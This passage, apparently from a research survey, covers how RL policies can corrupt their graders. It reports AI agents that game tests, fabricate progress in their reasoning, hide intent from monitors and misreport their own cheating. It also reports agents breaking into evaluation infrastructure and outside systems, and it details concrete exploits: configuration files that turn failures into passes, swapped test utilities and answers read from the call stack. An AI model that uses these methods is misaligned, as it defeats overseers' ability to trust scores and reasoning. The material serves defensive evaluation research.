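where *η* is the learning rate and *d*(*c*) is half the difference between the two judges' rescaled scores. The last factor, *k*(*c*), shows whether making the attempt more likely also strengthens the student's preference for the first judge's animal. A judge's taste therefore passes to the student only if it favours the attempts with a positive *k*.

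Judges from the other family, and larger judges with 8 billion parameters, also scored attempts differently depending on the animal. But they favoured different attempts than the student's own base model did, with a correlation of at most 0.12, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. One of the larger judges came from the student's own family, so belonging to the same family was not enough for transfer.

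### What a policy would still need to do

None of these experiments shows a policy sending a message to its grader. Subliminal learning changes a student's weights over thousands of examples, while a grader normally reads one artifact with its weights fixed. A statistical trace could raise a score only if reading it once shifted the verdict in the policy's favour. Training would then amplify the trace only if some attempts contained more of it than others.

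A deliberate message also requires the policy and the grader to share an encoding scheme. The grader would have to decode the message and act on it instead of following the rubric. Two copies of one model might arrive at the same scheme without communicating, but these studies don't test that. Training pressure on reasoning text has led models to encode their reasoning, but in those cases the same model writes and reads the code.

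Shared taste can cause errors in grades without any of these extra steps. Li et al. and Awuni et al. measured it in the verdicts of ordinary judges, so it is the best-supported of the three as a source of such errors, while the hidden message has the least support.

### A grader from another family

If a signal depends on a shared base model, using an unrelated grader is a natural remedy. In the preference leakage experiments, inflation was much lower when the judge came from a different model series. But those judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and weaker, which may explain part of the drop.

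A developer can also keep a related judge and have an unrelated model check its verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B as the first judge. When the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority, having a second Qwen model check the verdict raised accuracy from 66.5 to 74.0 percent. GPT-4o did better than the second Qwen model on three of the four biases tested, but no single checking model was best for every bias.

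A model's name is a poor guide to whether it is related to another model. Li and colleagues used Mistral and Qwen models as students and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama as judges. Comparing the names would have revealed no connection, even though some of the students had learned from the judge's answers. Most developers don't publish enough about their training data for an outsider to check for such a connection.

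Models can also share errors across families. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied 18 models from six families. For each pair of models *i* and *j*, they calculated

*B*(*i*, *j*) = mean of *a*ₜʷ (*Y*ᵢₜ *Y*ⱼₜ − *p*ᵢₜ *p*ⱼₜ), over all questions *t*

Here *Y* is 1 if a model gets the question wrong and 0 otherwise, *p* is its expected chance of failing a question of that difficulty, and *a* is how easy the question is. The exponent *w* gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. A positive *B* means the two models fail together more often than would be expected from difficulty alone.

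Judges with a higher *B* relative to a model also tended to endorse its answers too readily (correlation 0.51). Kuai and colleagues then gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the policy or with one another, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. The method needs questions with known answers, so it may miss errors that the judges share only on open-ended work.

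How much is lost by using an unrelated grader depends on which other models are available. If the policy is the most capable model for a task, any unrelated grader will be less capable at it and may miss flaws that a related one would catch. In a comparison of models from several families, a judge unrelated to one model may also be related to another. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5 percent of pairwise results relative to a panel that represented all four families equally.

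### Paraphrasing and calibration

A separate model could also rewrite the artifact before the grader sees it. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to remove one kind of feature at a time from the students' answers. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing the original style cut preference leakage from 17.5 percent to 9.0, removing the format cut it to 9.8, and removing the wording cut it to 11.2. For the Llama and Gemini pair, leakage fell less, from 18.8 percent to between 14.5 and 18.2.

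In a second test, paraphrasing did not help. Li and colleagues took comparisons that people had already judged and in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured the difference between two error rates:

error bias = *P*(judge picks the related answer | people preferred the other) − *P*(judge picks the other | people preferred the related answer)

GPT-4's error bias was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. The tests used different judges and different measures, and either difference could explain the conflict. The preference leakage score measures disagreement between two judges, and that disagreement can shrink while both judges still disagree with people.

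A copy of the policy would be a poor choice of paraphraser, because Gisler and colleagues showed that a biased teacher's paraphrases carry its trait even when they are faithful. They did not test whether a neutral model removes a trace from biased text. Even a neutral paraphraser would leave some hidden messages intact, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the policy's choice of examples and arguments.

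Paraphrasing also means the grader no longer scores the policy's original output. In Gisler and colleagues' data, a second judge rejected about 1 to 2 percent of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. That rate may be tolerable for essays, but a small change can repair a faulty proof or break a working program. And if a task asks for good style, the paraphrase removes part of what the grader should assess.

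Calibration corrects the judge's output without changing the artifact. In Li and colleagues' second test, the most effective method used a separate set of examples to adjust for bias, and reduced the error bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that corrects for many groups of answers at once, including groups the developer hasn't specified. This method also made the judge more accurate. These corrections address errors that recur across a group, such as answers from one model family, so they could miss a message hidden in a single artifact.

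## What happens when the grader sees the policy's reasoning?

Some graders receive the policy's chain of thought along with the artifact. A score that depends on the chain of thought usually breaks the first separation condition. The policy can then get credit for work it only claimed to have done, and training on such scores can teach it to leave its real plans out of its reasoning.

### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

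Models often write in their reasoning that they intend to cheat. OpenAI used this while training a reasoning model to make every test pass in half-finished code repositories. A second model, the *monitor*, read the reasoning model's reasoning, actions and outputs, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. A monitor that saw only the actions and outputs did much worse. During the run, the reasoning model discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments, and both caused large spikes in the monitor's detections.

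With a monitor this good, a developer might want to lower the reward whenever it finds a suspicious thought. The drawback comes from the way training treats the reasoning. Let *c* be the chain of thought, which the policy writes before the artifact *A*. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update follows the gradient of

(*S* − *S*_avg) · [log π(*c* | *X*) + log π(*A* | *X*, *c*)]

where *S*_avg is the average score of the attempts at the task, and π is the probability the policy assigns. The reasoning is part of the update even if the grader never sees it. In that case, though, *c* can affect the score only by changing the artifact, so training favours reasoning that leads to good work. If the grader reads *c*, training also favours reasoning that makes a good impression.

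Suppose two attempts produce the same patch, which passes the tests by recognising their inputs instead of fixing the bug. One chain of thought admits this, while the other describes the patch as a general fix. A grader that can't see the reasoning gives both the same score. A grader that can see it gives the attempt with the admission a lower score. The training update then makes such admissions rarer but does little to discourage the patch, because both attempts contain it. If the group also includes honest solutions, penalising the attempt that admitted to cheating does discourage some cheating, but the attempt that cheated without saying so still scores as well as the honest ones.

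*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes a similar experience. The company reports that optimising the reasoning directly may improve performance in the short run, but some misbehaviour remains and the model can learn to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong pressure of this kind on frontier reasoning models.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of how far feedback from a monitor can help a model avoid detection. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make the hacks harder for the monitor to detect. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 percent, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could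 read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of the hacks fell below that threshold.

Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor and considers the 50-attempt version unrealistically harsh. A reward that depends on the reasoning is only a number, so it provides less information than the monitor's explanations did, but a policy in training makes far more than 50 attempts.

### The same actions with a different account

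*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much an agent's reasoning can sway an LLM judge. The agents carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a room or finding a product. The judge decides whether an agent succeeded by reading its *trajectory*, a record of what the agent saw, thought and did at each step.

A pilot study compared two agents built on GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks each. One was told to report problems faithfully, and the other to use confident language and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but the judges overstated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9. Instructions about how to reason can also change what an agent does, so the pilot couldn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

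In the main experiment, the researchers collected 800 trajectories covering 659 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning at every step, leaving the actions and observations unchanged. Two of the five kinds of rewrite changed only the style, while the other three introduced misleading claims. Nine models then judged the original and rewritten versions.

| Rewrite | Type | Change to the reasoning |
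|---|---|---|
| Competence boosting | Style | More confident and fluent |
| Reflective reasoning | Style | Slower and more careful in tone |
| Progress fabrication | Content | Claims progress that never happened |
| Environment blaming | Content | Invents faults in the website |
| Task reinterpretation | Content | Redefines the goal to fit what the agent did |

In one trajectory, the user wanted a hot spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. The rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the original trajectory a failure but judged the rewritten version a success, even though the record still included the wrong click.

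The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed trajectories that a judge accepts as successes. Fabricated progress raised this rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, while confident style alone typically raised a judge's rate by 5 to 10 points. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27.3 points, or 93.8 percent of its original value, which implies an increase from about 29 to 56 percent.

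Relative increases can make a robust judge look fragile. The false positive rate of o4-mini rose by 117 percent, but only by 7.5 points, from about 6 to 14 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by a similar 7.8 points when the reasoning blamed the website, but that was a relative increase of 50 percent. *Gaming the Judge* attributes the robustness of o4-mini and GPT-5 mini to better use of the visual evidence. A judge's accuracy on the original trajectories was a poor predictor of how easily false reasoning would mislead it.

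Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the problem. When GPT-4o received written captions instead, fabricated progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points. Rewriting alone does not explain the result either, because Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the text in every condition and the reflective style had relatively little effect.

In the main experiment, another model wrote the false accounts after the fact, and in the pilot, the confident agent was following instructions. Neither shows that a policy would learn from its rewards to give such accounts. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier. But the effect is large enough to suggest that a policy could gain a lot by describing failed attempts as successes, if it already did so sometimes and training used judges like these.

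### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning helped every judge. When the reasoning included fabricated progress, the warning reduced the rise in the false positive rate from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. A rubric method, in which the judge first lists the key points that a successful attempt must cover, helped less consistently than the warning.

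Extra computation helped most against changes of style. One method was to sample several verdicts and take the majority. Increasing the number of verdicts from 4 to 32 reduced the effect of a confident style on GPT-4o from about 23 to 15 percent, but reduced the effect of fabricated progress only from about 93 to 84 percent. (These appear to be relative increases in the false positive rate, since the figure for fabricated progress matches GPT-4o's relative increase in the main experiment.) A majority vote reduces random errors, but if the judge accepts a false claim most of the time, the majority verdict will usually be wrong too.

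The other method was to let the judge reason for longer. For Claude Sonnet 4, raising the limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced the effect of fabricated progress from about 36 to 22 percent. Raising the limit helped against the confident style only up to 4,000 tokens, and still larger budgets reduced the benefit.

Judges can't be misled by reasoning they don't see, but leaving it out lowered their *recall*, the share of successful trajectories they accept, by up to 13 points. One likely reason is that clicks are hard to interpret without an explanation of what each was for. Strong warnings also reduced recall, and the judges hardest to fool accepted the fewest successes. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these measures mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling success from failure.

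A drop in recall harms training less than a judge that accepts false claims. Missed successes make the reward less informative, but a policy can't fix them by changing its account of what it did. A developer may also be able to recover the lost information from another source. For example, the browser could record what each click changed on the page, so the judge wouldn't need the policy's explanation.

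### The exposures at Anthropic

Developers who intend to keep reasoning out of the reward don't always succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this happened at Anthropic. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation, and CoT stands for chain of thought.)

Claude Opus 4 was the earliest case, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid training against the reasoning at all. The evaluation organisation METR examined the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the confusion.

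In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. The paragraph clarified that the company had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a technical error that had exposed the chain of thought to the reward. Redwood puts the affected share at under 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

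The April 2026 risk update reported a much larger error. In about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. In some of these episodes, a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, also had access. The error was confined to operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic says the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the 8 percent figure applies only to Mythos Preview.

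In August 2026, Anthropic published new estimates and described them as lower bounds. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the figures:

| Model | Share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April. The August estimates cover only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain part of the difference. The company also said it had believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure, but later found more.

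Anthropic's view of the harm has also changed. In April, it was uncertain whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, were worrying. When it wrote long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. Other tests were more reassuring. Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation. Replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, so it had apparently not been using a hidden code.

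By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result alone can't establish the cause, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6 and the same error had affected both models.

### OpenAI's exposure and the dispute over harm

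Redwood Research's post about Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI has since disclosed that it, too, accidentally let graders see the reasoning of several models in the GPT-5 series. It had built a system to detect such exposure automatically and used it to scan past training runs. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account, which Redwood saw in draft. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories.

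OpenAI concluded that letting the graders see the models' reasoning was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It had no easily measured effect on the rewards. The models' *monitorability score*, which measures how well a monitor can use their reasoning to detect misbehaviour, stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

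The reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that this evidence removed 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large, general effect unlikely, but it could easily miss a rare one. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and also compared graders that didn't see it with each other, using slightly different prompts. The reviewer points out that if changing the prompt alone makes two graders disagree 3 percent of the time, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changes the score 1 percent of the time.

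The review gives a hypothetical example in which the policy mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up. The rest of its reasoning and the monitorability score would stay the same.

The share of all trajectories in which this would happen is

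1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high for this example. That figure would fit another case in the review, in which the reasoning changes the score in 1 percent of the affected trajectories.

Even 15 in a million can add up to a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the example covers 150 million. If a trajectory averages 15,000 tokens (an invented figure), that is 10,000 trajectories in which the policy mentions the goal and loses reward for it. The remaining trajectories don't necessarily cancel this effect, because nothing in them rewards the policy for mentioning the goal.

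The scale of OpenAI's training is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly. The reviewer thinks that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of that training may exceed the training used in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. With the corrected share, that comparison is less certain in the power-seeking goal example.

The reviewer also assumes that training changes the reasoning in proportion to the reasoning's influence on the reward. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, a million trajectories would then change it about as much as 100 trajectories in which it accounts for all of the variation. The assumption holds for the simplest algorithms with small updates, but it can fail for GRPO because GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

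OpenAI tested how much exposure to the grader it takes to change a model's reasoning. The amounts of training it tested did not change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any of the released models. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects other properties to change at different speeds and wants experiments on rare mentions of misaligned goals.

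Redwood Research offers a reason to expect such a difference. Training against the reasoning probably affects thoughts a model doesn't need to write down more than thoughts it needs for solving a task. A model working through a long calculation can't easily leave out the steps, but it can complete almost any task without mentioning that it wants power.

OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the power-seeking example unlikely, but couldn't share their justification. They may have read enough trajectories to know that such statements didn't occur at that rate. The reviewer estimated a probability of about 3 percent that the exposure had suppressed such statements, and wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

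Even in that case, a monitor would probably still catch the model trying to do something harmful, because the model would tend to reason about the action. Losing evidence that the model is misaligned in the first place would be the greater harm. Redwood Research adds that this loss could spread to later models, since OpenAI trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones. Anthropic does this too, and Mythos Preview first learned to reason from the transcripts of earlier Claude models.

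Even if the grader never sees the policy's reasoning, penalising something in the output can also suppress it in the reasoning. *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* found this in toy environments.

### Checking whether the reward depends on the reasoning

The simplest check is to look at what the grader receives. Redwood suggests that reading the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error at Anthropic, provided the reader knew that the chain of thought should not be there. If the chain of thought is exposed to the grader in 8 percent of episodes, the chance that 100 random episodes include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 percent.

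The earlier error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find this way. If 0.01 percent of episodes are exposed, a sample of 100 has only about a 1 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance would require about 30,000 samples. Sampling from each environment separately would help, because errors like Anthropic's can be confined to a few of them. Redwood also suggests focusing some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

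For checks on a larger scale, Redwood proposes altering the reasoning in randomly chosen trajectories, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the reward moves. This is the design of *Gaming the Judge* applied to the training system itself. For each episode *i*, with reasoning *c* and altered reasoning *c*′, the developer computes

*D*(*i*) = mean *S*(*X*, *A*, *c*′) − mean *S*(*X*, *A*, *c*)

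where each mean covers repeated runs of the grader. For an agent, *A* here includes the recorded actions and observations. If the reasoning never reaches the grader, *D* differs from zero only by chance. When the grader is a test suite that always gives the same result, a single change in the score is enough to reveal a leak.

Measuring the effect of seeing the reasoning takes many more runs when the LLM judge is noisy. Suppose its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, and access to the reasoning raises the score by 1 point in 1 percent of cases, as in one of the reviewer's examples. The average score then rises by only 0.01 points, and it would take about 80,000 pairs of scores to separate that increase from the noise by two standard errors.

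Random alterations are also unlikely to reveal a grader that reacts only to rare statements. If the policy mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 percent of trajectories, deleting the reasoning from 1,000 of them would test the grader's reaction to that goal about once. A developer could instead insert such a statement into every sampled trajectory and check whether the score falls. Each pair of scores would then help measure the effect in the reviewer's hypothetical example, but the method only covers statements that the developer thought to test.

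Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken about two person-weeks. Anthropic intends its new controls to bring exposure below 0.1 percent of episodes, according to a news item on the brokerage website Webull. In a run of 100 million episodes (again an invented figure), reasoning could still be exposed in almost 100,000.

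## How do agents change their score through a shared machine?

Confident reasoning can mislead an LLM judge but not a test suite. But a test suite has to run a program to grade it, so during grading the agent's code can affect any files, tools and processes it shares with the tests.

In a typical coding task, the agent edits a software repository inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. When the agent finishes, the grading software adds hidden tests and starts a test program. The test program loads the agent's code, often into the same process, compares the code's outputs with the expected values and writes a log. The grading software then assigns a score based on the log.

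A rule *g* turns the log *R* into a score, *S* = *g*(*R*). Protecting *g* isn't enough, because the agent's code was running while the test program produced *R*. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives the Inspect framework as an example. Its scorers run outside the agent's container, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code usually runs it in the container where the agent worked.

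### Four assumptions behind a test result

Graders are designed on the assumption that the agent can't reach the expected answers. In a case METR reported, the scorer had already calculated the right answer before it ran the model's code. The code inspected the call stack, a running program's record of which functions are waiting for a result, and retrieved the answer from it. The code could not have produced that answer if run anywhere else. An agent may instead find the answer while it is still working and submit it. Like copying a fix from a later version of the repository, this breaks neither separation condition, so a fixed-artifact comparison won't reveal it.

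Graders also rely on the log being accurate. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a patch can falsify the log on SWE-bench. Before grading, the benchmark restores a known set of test files but leaves any new files the agent added. The test program automatically loads a certain configuration file if one is present, and that file can change how the program reports results. Nine lines in such a file can turn nearly every failure on the benchmark into a pass. The file is part of the patch, so copying the patch to a new container also copies the exploit.

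A third assumption is that the agent hasn't altered the tests or the tools they rely on. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent can replace a download utility that the test setup uses later. The replacement installs a modified test program that always reports success. The exploit is outside the files the agent was asked to produce, so grading those files on a clean machine would expose it.

When several tests share an environment, grading them correctly depends on no test leaving behind anything that affects the next. Houlamy and colleagues found that this fails in a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version. The Python version can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer, so a submission can pass even if its C version prints nothing. Information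 can also pass between separate runs. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, agents used a package server's shared credentials to build a message board, where they left notes for other runs.

### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to find such weaknesses. The agent (Claude Code in their experiments) maps how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for known types of flaw and then writes an exploit. The exploit must aim for the highest possible score without doing the tasks, run through the benchmark's official entry point, and use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

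The audit covered ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks, including bug fixing, web browsing and machine learning. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, the exploit succeeded on all the database tasks but scored below 90 percent overall.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in eight classes:

| Flaw class | Example from the audit |
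|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in the same process |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution in the grader | AgentBench's grader can execute part of the agent's answer as code |
| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
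| Weak string matching | Some WebArena tasks accept a long list of guesses if it contains the right answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench doesn't treat a crash in its grader as a failed submission |
| Trust in untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a folder the agent can write to |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives a container unnecessary control over the host machine |

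Prompt injection, weak string matching and gaps in the scoring logic are faults in the grader itself and don't require a shared machine. The other faults give the agent access to something it shouldn't have, or place too much trust in its output.

The number of flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either one task or every task. Isolation failures were less common than some other classes of flaw, but a single one could expose an entire benchmark. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit relied on poor isolation, trust in untrusted output, or both. The audit measures how high a cheating agent could score, not how much cheating has inflated published results.

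### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked, but BenchJack found new exploits when it audited the repaired versions. The repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

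After up to three rounds of repair and renewed attack, the share of hackable tasks fell below 10 percent on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. BenchJack could no longer hack any tasks on WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues credit the original designs of the benchmarks that responded well to repair, which had features such as strong isolation and a structured format for results. Where the agent and the grader share a process, a repair can block one exploit, but the agent's code keeps the same access as before.

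This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is not a clean test of it. The researchers chose the four benchmarks after seeing that the first repair had worked on them. One of the four was SWE-bench Pro, whose major flaws, according to the audit, were isolation failure and trust in untrusted output, so the class of flaw did not predict whether repairs would succeed. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no exploit. The repairs were a response to BenchJack's own attacks, so a different attacker might still succeed.

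### Models that cheat without being told to

BenchJack's agent had instructions to find exploits, but several evaluators have found that ordinary coding agents look for shortcuts without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously hacked the reward in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs.

Other evaluations found that cheating succeeded much less often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs with an LLM and had people check each case of successful cheating. o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as a real fix, and o3 solved two after looking up a newer version of the code. Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, several models edited the tests, but this had no effect because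 SWE-bench restores the test files before grading.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. UK AISI used an LLM monitor that may miss cases, so it treats its reported cheating rates as lower bounds.

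In one of those tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network controls and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks, according to Houlamy and colleagues.

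Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models also often left the cheating out of their chain of thought, which a monitor could read.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for answers even when none are available. The 20 tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects whose public history contains the fixes. Gui removed the later history from each repository, cut off the network and let the models read files but not change them. Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix. Typically, a model began with an honest attempt, then searched the repository for later changes when it got stuck. Some then examined the raw storage of git, the program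 that tracks the repository's history, or searched the rest of the disk for newer source code and hidden tests.

Some of the commands that Gui counts, such as listing installed libraries, are also common in ordinary debugging, so the count may include innocent behaviour. Gui excluded routine viewing of the full history and solutions that a model had memorised in training. Gui argues that the models learned to search for fixes in training environments that leaked them, but didn't examine how the models were trained.

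The attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest problems, which makes them especially harmful in training. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a hard task, of which seven fail honestly and one passes by cheating (the numbers are made up). With scores of 0 and 1, GRPO gives the cheating attempt a rescaled value of +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. If all eight had passed, as might happen on an easy task, every attempt would get a value of 0, including the one that cheated.

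Cheating on hard tasks also distorts estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

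| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also cautions that the wording of the task and the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

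### Agents that read old results

An evaluator can leak answers by saving results where agents can read them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes running automated systems that improved prompts for tasks such as reviewing contracts. In early runs, the agents could read the workspaces where the software had saved the results of previous evaluations. They found these files, looked up the expected answer to the current case and copied it. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string."

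Agents with access to old results scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. With the same prompt, but in a clean environment without the old results or tools, the score was 32 out of 47 (68.1 percent). Across six sets of cases, the runs with access to the old results always scored 100 percent, while the clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. The gap may partly reflect the loss of legitimate help from the tools.

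A mistake in one of the cases exposed the copying. The expected answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal breach of contract. No honest analysis would reach that conclusion, yet the agents passed the case. Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases and investigates any perfect score. This can detect copying without revealing how the agent got the answers, but an agent that copied only some of them could avoid investigation.

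### How the behaviour spreads between agents

Coding agents often build on one another's work, so an exploit that one agent learns can reach agents that never trained on it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four open models training documents about the testing environment. They then trained the models with GRPO on programming problems, rewarding them for passing a leaky test suite, and all four learned to cheat.

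The experimenters chose two of these models as sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly added a configuration file that changed the reported results. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mainly made the test program exit early and report success. Each source provided passing programs from other tasks, and a target model used them as references when it wrote its own. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the leaky tests and failed a stricter check that ran the solution outside the test program.

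The next table shows how often some of the targets submitted hacks after seeing ten programs from a source.

| Target model | Source that mainly adds a configuration file | Source that mainly ends the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
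| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test infrastructure, whereas a command to end the program has no obvious connection to the task. Some targets may therefore have copied the file without meaning to cheat. The rate on the first submission can also understate how often a model hacks. When GPT-5.5's first submission failed and it received the error messages, it went on to submit a hack in 14.5 percent of cases if it had seen three programs from the first source, and in 24.9 percent if it had seen ten.

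The exploits also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and through written plans. When the Qwen source wrote the plans, every target model tested produced some hacks. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate, with hacks on 40.9 percent of problems when both the plan and the code could change in response to feedback. When an ordinary model wrote the plans, the rate never exceeded 1 percent.

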